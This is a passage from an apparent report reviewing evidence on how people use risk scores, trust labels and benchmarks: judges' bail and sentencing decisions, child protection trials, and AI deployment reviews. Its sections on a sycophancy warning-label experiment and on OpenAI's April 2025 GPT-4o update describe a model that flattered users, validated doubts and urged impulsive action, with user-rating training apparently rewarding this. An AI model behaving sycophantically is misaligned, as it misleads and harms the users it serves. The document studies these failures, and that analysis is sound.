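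A company that buys an AI system is usually closer to the conditions that Logg's team studied. It has not seen the score fail, because failures come later and often at other companies, and without a score it might have to rely on a salesperson's opinion. Both would encourage it to rely on the score. An experienced security team with its own test results may give the score too little weight. And if a highly rated system fails publicly, buyers may abandon a rating method that is still better than their alternatives. These predictions come from laboratory tasks and would need testing on actual purchases.

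### Numbers and words

Words such as "likely" can hide disagreement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of American military planners who privately put a plan's chance of success at about 30%, but called this "a fair chance" in their written report to President Kennedy. The report's author expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Readers can misunderstand a grade such as "Good" in the same way.

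Many intelligence agencies prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers, partly because they fear that numbers make a guess look more scientific than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave participants fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Some participants saw probabilities in words and others saw the matching percentages, such as 65% for "likely". Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

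Numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points among 1,458 online participants, though they should have raised it if they created false confidence. Among 208 national security officials at one military college, the average effect across all proposals was only −0.10 and could easily be chance (p = 0.49). In a second group of 199 officials, who read one version of the hostage proposal, numbers lowered support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

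The evidence for officials therefore depends heavily on one scenario, but the results for that scenario are consistent. The same version of the hostage proposal lowered support by 0.92 points in the first group of officials and by 0.98 online. Arithmetic may be part of the reason. The analysts in the story saw a 65% chance that the hostages were at the site and an 80% chance of saving them if they were, so the chance of success was:

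0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

Readers who saw "likely" and "very likely" could not multiply the two probabilities, and the two phrases together sound better than 52%. Friedman and his co-authors do not settle on a cause. The numbers may have made people think more carefully about risk, or people may dislike acting on numerical guesses.

The experiment does not show that trust scores also make people cautious. The officials read probabilities of particular events, which a score of 82 out of 100 does not give. Both versions of the story also stressed that the estimates were subjective and the information incomplete. People might react differently to a vendor's score without such a warning.

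Numbers had a worse effect on people who produced the estimates. In a second experiment, officials and online participants judged 35 statements, for instance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases between "remote" and "almost certain". The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

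Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a statement a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident errors raise the score sharply. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers converted the percentages into the same seven levels as the phrases. Officials who used percentages had average scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and among online participants the gap was 11%. Two other ways of translating the phrases reduced the gap for officials to 6% and 8%.

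Officials who used percentages did worse because they were overconfident. Their answers were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used phrases. Among participants who were more accurate than the median, the choice between percentages and phrases made no significant difference, so training may solve much of the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study with 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. This suggests that AI assessors who must estimate how often a failure will occur should still give a number, and should be trained to do so.

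Friedman's experiments compared numbers with words, so they don't show whether an exact number carries more authority than a round one. Some evidence on that comes from negotiation. *Precise Offers Are Potent Anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found that people made counteroffers closer to the opening offer when it was precise than when it was round. Recipients also assumed that someone who made a precise offer knew more about the item's value. If buyers of AI systems react similarly, false precision would make a rating of 725 out of 1,000 look better informed than a B based on the same tests.

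### Stated accuracy and the weight given to risk

Many AI developers publish an accuracy figure from a test before customers have used the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined how such figures affect people's trust in a model. Lay participants predicted the results of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy participants observed affected how often participants switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they observed.

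When a company buys a model, it may have nothing to compare the stated figure with. A large enough trial on its own data before the purchase would provide a comparison. Ten cases would be too few to reliably expose a false claim of 95% accuracy, because a model with 80% accuracy gets at least nine out of ten right about 38% of the time.

A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 lay participants to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. In the pretrial setting, seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, it made participants more averse to risk, which reduced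 the aid they granted by 8.3%.

These shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions. A loan programme is meant to help people as well as recover its money, and the score measured only the second aim. The same could happen when a hospital considers an AI system for a short-staffed department. A safety score would make the system's risk easy to see, while nobody may have measured the harm to patients from waiting.

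The direction in which a trust score would push the decision is less certain. Green and Chen's participants saw predictions of bad outcomes, such as a defendant failing to return to court. A trust score presents similar information in reassuring terms, so it might make people less concerned about risk. An experiment could test this by showing some buyers "90% safe" and others "10% unsafe" for the same system.

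### Certificates and warning labels

Evidence is mixed on whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 others. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that certification labels had no effect on trust. The results may differ because a label helps only when people doubt a system, and adds nothing once their trust passes a certain level.

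In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured people's decisions as well as their attitudes. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to choose how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no quality information; a second had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing agency; a third had one that was formally verified; and a fourth had a certified human adviser. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, which makes it stronger evidence than a test on selected cases.

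| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers (p = 0.538 for investment). The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, but many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could change the median substantially. Mean investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified adviser than with the one without information. Because answers varied widely, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The experiment therefore does not show that verification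 changes behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Verification made people feel they understood the adviser better, although they had learned something about only one property of the system and little about how it chose investments. A trust score could have the same effect on a manager who reads a model's report card. The manager might then feel familiar with the model and ask fewer questions, although the experiment did not test this.

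News of the investment's result affected trust far more than any certificate did. The researchers told a random half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year, and the others that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, even though participants read that market conditions were one reason for the result. They largely disregarded evidence about the system's quality and reacted strongly to an outcome that depended partly on luck. An organisation that judges a rated system by its first few months could make the same mistake.

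Professional buyers might use a label differently from consumers. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI or software, and showed them labels similar to the European Union's energy labels that graded models on performance and efficiency. Many liked the simplicity, and one software developer said that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". Deciding quickly saves time but is risky if the label leaves out something that matters for the use. The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was. The study had few volunteers and did not measure decisions, so it can suggest how labels might work but not how often they do.

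Labels can also warn people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label, a second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

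Stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. They did not significantly change whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. But the contrast between trust and influence is weaker than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, which is close to the effect on objectivity, and the margins of error include reductions of up to about 0.2. The warnings therefore had a small effect on opinions of the chatbot and may also have slightly reduced its influence.

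Behaviour also differed from opinion in the flight simulator, where the students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed its mistakes. A low trust score might likewise lower employees' opinion of an AI system without making them check its answers more often. A company that relies on warnings as a safeguard should measure how many wrong answers its employees catch.

### Colleagues, training and responsibility

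Most of these participants decided alone, while companies often have several people review a purchase. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 pairs with 48 individuals in the same flight simulator. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A co-pilot, who also had arithmetic problems to solve, did not significantly change either number. Two reviewers who read the same trust score may do no better than one if neither looks at the evidence behind it.

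Skitka also found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias and its two types of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the normal training, but had no effect on omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training can reduce the bias without eliminating it.

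Omission errors may be harder to prevent through training because nothing on the screen prompts a check, whereas a wrong instruction gives people something to compare with the gauges. A company using trust scores might do better to run a fixed list of tests regardless of the score than to remind people to be careful.

The form of the score could matter too. BrainFacts describes research on AI-assisted hiring in which people made better use of ratings on several factors than of a single score from zero to five. This supports showing RiskRubric's separate pillar scores alongside the overall grade. Telling participants that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, which suggests that naming a responsible person will not by itself make that person check more carefully. However, the participants had much less to lose than an employee who signs a contract.

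The stakes in most of these experiments were small or imaginary. Dietvorst's participants could earn a few dollars, and those in the robo-advisor study risked no money of their own. None of them had a sales target, a manager who had already announced a launch date, or a lawyer who would later ask why they had ignored a rating. These pressures could make people more careful, but they could also make it safer for an employee to follow a bad score than to override it.

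## What judges and caseworkers do with risk scores

Judges and child protection workers use risk scores in real cases and usually make the final decision themselves. A wrong decision can jail someone needlessly or leave a child in danger, so these officials have much more at stake than participants in an experiment. Researchers can also use court and hospital records to check what happened afterwards. Field studies show that officials respond to scores, though often not as the designers intended. The clearest improvements in outcomes so far have been in child protection, not in the courts.

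### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison places, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and it used a risk score to choose them. The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. From July 2002, judges across the state received a worksheet with a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick meant the offender had scored below a cutoff, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

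Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so any jump in sentences at the cutoff reflects the recommendation. Offenders just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Even so, judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert someone.

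To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Incarceration of eligible offenders did not change on average, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset more lenient ones for people with low scores. This reshuffling should have reduced crime if the score had helped judges identify the most dangerous offenders, but reconvictions did not fall, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. The 2024 version of their paper also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

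Judges overrode the score partly because they had aims the score did not account for. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable. Use of the score made offenders under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised that figure to 15. Many of the overrides were therefore deliberate leniency rather than errors of prediction, but they limited how much the score could reduce crime.

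Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, but they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence. One reason was that judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

The state's separate score for sex offenders could only make the sentencing guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Several judges told the researchers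 they felt more comfortable releasing someone when they could point to a low score. The score only ranked offenders and did not give anyone's probability of reoffending, so it seems less likely that judges became more lenient because they learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

### Information and cover in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines Kentucky's decision to add a recommendation to a risk score that judges already had. Because judges already had the score, this change is a better test of whether a score informs judges or protects them.

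Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, the officer calculated a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) lists in *Who decides?*. For example, a pending case added seven points and an earlier felony conviction added one. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

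In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change how the score was calculated. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk".

If a recommendation matters only as information about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges already knew the risk level. Albright contrasts this with a model in which judges also care about blame. A judge in the model releases a defendant without money bail if:

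P(misconduct) × blame for the release < P(detention) × cost of detention

In an invented example, a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), and the judge counts the blame for it as a downside of 10. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a downside of 2. The expected downside for the judge is then 1.5 for release and 1 for money bail, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation halves the blame, the expected downside of release falls to 0.75 and the judge chooses release, even though the defendant's risk of misconduct is unchanged.

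Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. In low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the rise may have come from some judges hearing it for the first time.

To separate the two effects, Albright first estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law. Defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so a jump in decisions at that boundary reflects the label alone. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which implies judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9).

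At the boundary between moderate and high risk, both the label and the recommendation differed. The jump there grew from 6.5 points before the law to 12.7 after it, an increase of 6.2. Some of this increase could come from the 20% of cases in which judges had not used the label before. Albright calculates that the label's own effect was at most 8.1 points, so the effect of the recommendation was at least:

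6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

Just above the boundary, judges released 16% of defendants without money bail. An effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is therefore an increase of roughly 30% to 40%, even though the judges had no new information about the defendants.

A simpler check gives the same result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had none of the listed risk factors. A judge could see at once that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

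These results show convincingly that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's knowledge of the risk. It is less clear whether it did so by reducing blame, because Albright did not measure what judges feared. Judges may instead have accepted the legislature's policy, or found it easier not to give a reason. In a shorter summary, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which is also consistent with these explanations. The direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

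Albright studied judges' decisions under the law, while Megan Stevenson's earlier *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) followed what happened to defendants. The law greatly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, so a recommendation may need renewed support to keep influencing decisions.

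The most direct way to test a score's effect is to randomly decide when a judge sees it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) did this with a pretrial score and found little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. The trial involved a single judge, so it cannot show how other judges would respond.

### Whether overrides improve on the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city to test a common defense of human oversight, that officials can correct wrong scores. Judges there see a score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation.

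A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss court or are arrested again. If only 10 of the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

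Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants a strict judge detains resemble some of those a lenient judge releases. The researchers used the released defendants to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved. This required some extrapolation, but different methods gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. These results assume that a bail judge's only legitimate aim is to prevent misconduct, which is the legal standard in that city. The same test would be unfair to Virginia's sentencing judges, who may also consider how much punishment a young offender deserves.

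The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A judge's override rate is therefore not a sign of how good their judgement is. The better judges differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not identify its best judges by seniority.

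Public scrutiny does not seem to improve the use of scores either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates among defendants changed little. This pattern is consistent with judges using the recommendations to protect themselves when voters were watching.

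### Scores that direct attention in child protection

In American child protection, workers have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a score to support this decision (N = 4,681). Teams of about six people met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For some families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. They did not have to consult or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions.

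Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams had access to the score. The total share of reports that led to an investigation stayed the same, so the improvement came from investigating different families. Gaps in harm by race, gender and income also shrank by about half. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors, while teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children.

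Surprisingly, teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the score instead let them spend less effort on the family's history with the agency, which it already summarised, and pay more attention to information it did not contain: the new allegation, every child named in the report and which adult had custody.

Given this result, an observer who checked only whether the teams followed the score might have wrongly concluded that they were ignoring it. Grimon and Mills also estimated that a rule forcing an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped, because workers were already good at recognising high-scoring children who would come to little harm.

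The trial took place in one county, and an effect this large without extra investigations needs confirmation elsewhere. But its main outcome is strong evidence because it comes from hospital records rather than the agency's own judgements.

In a second trial, officials' decisions moved closer to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. The benefit is harder to judge than in the first trial, because placing more children in foster care is a serious burden on families and later reports measure harm less directly than injuries do.

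A fault in one agency's scoring tool sometimes showed call workers a score that misstated a family's risk, which let researchers study how workers respond to wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations after its introduction, but that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. In an earlier paper on the same tool, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow recommendations based on wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

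The call workers seem to have been better at spotting wrong outputs than the students in the flight simulator, probably in part because their job already required them to hear the allegation and read the family's records. The study shows that some workers noticed something was wrong, but it doesn't show that they caught every error or that their overrides protected children.

### Why the results differ

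Judges in Kentucky and Virginia complied with recommendations at similar rates, although the two states had different requirements for ignoring one, so the ease of ignoring a recommendation does not seem to explain the courts' results. To ignore a recommendation, Kentucky's judges had to say a few words to the officer. In Virginia, a recommendation for diversion only added diversion to the sentences that complied with the guidelines, so a judge could choose a normal jail term without written justification. Kentucky's judges released about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail after the law (31% plus 15 points), and Virginia's judges followed 44% of recommendations for diversion.

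The share of people who receive a leniency recommendation may matter more. Kentucky recommended leniency in 90% of cases, which left few defendants without a recommendation for judges to treat more harshly. Virginia aimed to recommend it for only a quarter of eligible offenders, and judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. Similarly, if a company awards a badge to its safest systems, managers could treat every system without one as dangerous.

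Stevenson and Doleac argue that a risk score is unlikely to lead to reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. A penalty would help where most overrides are mistakes, as in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, although it would also discourage overrides by the best judges. It would be harmful where officials know something important that the score leaves out, as the child protection teams did.

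Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked, but they could not tell which parts of it mattered, so it was not useful to them. The child protection teams discussed each case and wrote down the main points, which may have helped them use what they knew. Nobody has tested this explanation, and adding a second person made no difference in the flight simulator.

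Judges and caseworkers also get uneven feedback on their decisions. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but will never learn that a detained one would have behaved well. McKay notes that this can push officials towards harsh decisions. Child protection agencies can miss the opposite error. When an agency decides not to investigate, the family may never know about the report, and the agency learns of a mistake only if someone reports the child again. A score built from thousands of past cases can correct for the few that an official remembers, but it does so less well if the records have the same gaps.

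Officials' opinion of the tool probably also affects how they use it. The workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills had helped design their score and knew what it left out. Virginia's judges were much more divided. *Judging Risk* found that their use of the score varied widely, and a survey found similar disagreement about whether it belonged in sentencing at all. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score misrepresenting risk can damage the legitimacy of the officials who rely on it. One judge may therefore be wary of relying on a score that would protect another from criticism.

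### What applies to a company approving an AI system

A company that sets a gate for trust scores adds a recommendation to a prediction, as Kentucky did. Where to set the gate is a policy choice that cannot be derived from the scores. Albright calculates that recommending release without money bail only for scores below 4 would have matched Kentucky judges' existing practice, but the state set the threshold at 14. If a company lowers its gate from 80 to 70, its managers may approve more systems without any new evidence about them. The company could measure the gate's effect by introducing the score some months before the gate and comparing approvals in the two periods.

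Whether protecting decision-makers from blame is harmful depends on the pressures they already faced. Judges are more likely to be criticised for releasing someone than for detaining someone needlessly, so this protection may have made Kentucky's decisions more balanced. A manager also risks blame if an approved system causes harm, but often has a launch date or sales target that favours approval. Fear of blame is then one of the few reasons for caution, and a good score could remove it. The harm would fall mostly on customers and other outsiders.

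The child protection trial suggests that a score is better used to save time on the evidence it summarises, so that reviewers can spend that time on what it omits. A trust score based on a model's published test results contains little information about the deploying company's own data, the people who will use the system or the actions the system will be able to take, so reviewers could concentrate on those. They could also write down a provisional decision before they see the score, so that the company has a record of when the score changed their minds.

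Other parts of the evidence do not transfer. A pretrial score predicts a defined event, so researchers can check whether a judge or an algorithm was right. Most trust scores do not predict any particular event. A court also makes thousands of similar decisions, while a deployment committee may make a few dozen about very different systems. Suppose that 10% of the systems a company approves with a score later cause a serious incident, compared with 20% of those it approves without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of approvals needed in each group is about:

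7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 196

A company that approves 30 systems a year would need 13 years to collect both groups, even if the score halved the rate of incidents. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.4 points in the bail study would take more than 3,000 approvals in each group. Companies would have to pool their records to learn whether their overrides are any good.

Companies deciding whether to deploy an AI system have one advantage over courts. A judge cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a system that one company rejects is often in use at another. Its record there is imperfect evidence, because the other company may use it for different tasks or with stronger safeguards. Such records could still show that some of the rejected systems were good.

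## How AI developers and buyers use scores

Evidence on AI deployment is less rigorous than the evidence from courts and child protection. Much of it consists of interviews and developers' own explanations for releasing a model. These can show what persuaded people, but not what they would have done if the score had been different.

### What practitioners do with benchmark results

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, for example a new version with the previous one.

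A low score was more likely to stop a model's release than a high score was to secure it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A scientist who worked on products said that when a score dropped, colleagues looked for the mistake, sometimes late at night, so that they could substitute another version before the release. This fits the earlier calculation, in which failing a test is stronger evidence about a system than passing it. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a sudden drop usually points to a fault engineers can find, while a rise is weak evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

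Interviewees disagreed about how often benchmarks determine decisions. A software developer said, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. But the scientist became nervous when colleagues cited one as evidence that a model was ready. Hardy and colleagues report what interviewees tended to say, not how many decisions depended on a benchmark.

Researchers were the most satisfied with benchmarks, because a higher score was often their goal. One team leader said that a paper whose method didn't beat the benchmark would not get published. Product and policy staff had to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they couldn't learn that by comparing it with another model. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Trust scores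 are sold largely for comparing different companies' models, which is the use he distrusted.

Many of the product and policy staff therefore built their own tests. One company had its employees check outputs by hand because no benchmark covered the data its customers cared about. The product scientist could not use public safety benchmarks because his company defined safety by its own policy. Even people who were happy with their benchmarks also wanted humans to try the model. A policy researcher valued human testing because it still works when a new type of model makes old tests obsolete.

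Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped their work would help people compare models and hold companies to account, but those in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own deployed systems. They relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and on user logs and feedback.

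One of the five benchmark creators said that a bad score has no clear consequence, while a good one lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". Another had published his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company had adopted it. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The fifth gave each of his datasets an expiry date because he expected models to be trained on the prompts as soon as they were public.

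Samples of nineteen and five people are too small to show how common any practice is. Both teams recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about benchmarks. Practitioners may also describe their decisions as more careful than they were. Hardy's interviews date from September 2024, when models were much weaker.

If the accounts are accurate, though, people outside the company usually can't check whether the evidence supported the release. The logs and internal tests that influenced the decision usually stay private, and the public benchmark score had little influence on it.

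### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one release in which the scores conflicted with testers' impressions. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

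OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates at the time. OpenAI ran each model on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do direct harm. Finally, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

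The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

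The testers' warning was easy to outweigh because they identified no specific fault and did not indicate how much harm might follow, while the A/B test measured a benefit. But the test could not have settled whether they were right. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a test, so sycophancy may have caused the good result.

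OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so this case is not enough to conclude that impressions are better than metrics. If the testers had often felt that way, ignoring a vague complaint was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The studies in which formulas beat experts do not answer the question either, because the formulas and the experts were predicting the same outcome. In OpenAI's case, the ratings measured whether users liked the model, while the testers had noticed something else about it.

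OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made clear the problem that the review had missed. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

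Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has added a test, but OpenAI's promise about qualitative signals is much harder to verify because it matters only when good metrics and testers' bad impressions conflict again. If OpenAI then stops a launch, the public will learn about it only if the company says so. A list of the launches that testers objected to, with OpenAI's response to each, would show whether their objections now affect its decisions. OpenAI should also name the person who made each decision, which it did not do in its account of the April launch.

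### Release thresholds in safety frameworks

Many leading developers have a more formal procedure for catastrophic risks. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds for the existing safeguards to be appropriate. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, once it had added the required safeguards and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a higher number means stricter protection.

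A high score on these tests, unlike a high trust score, is a reason for concern because it means the model is more capable of something dangerous. A test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability therefore makes the model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks) more than doubled the model's performance compared with the standard scaffold. Testing with only the standard scaffold would have underestimated what the model could do.

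Most frameworks leave their capability thresholds vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for stating them in numbers. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift" for an attacker, with no definition of how much help is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months.

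The requirements for safeguards are even vaguer. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its protections against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. A framework can therefore require "sufficient" safeguards without giving outsiders a way to tell whether the company has them.

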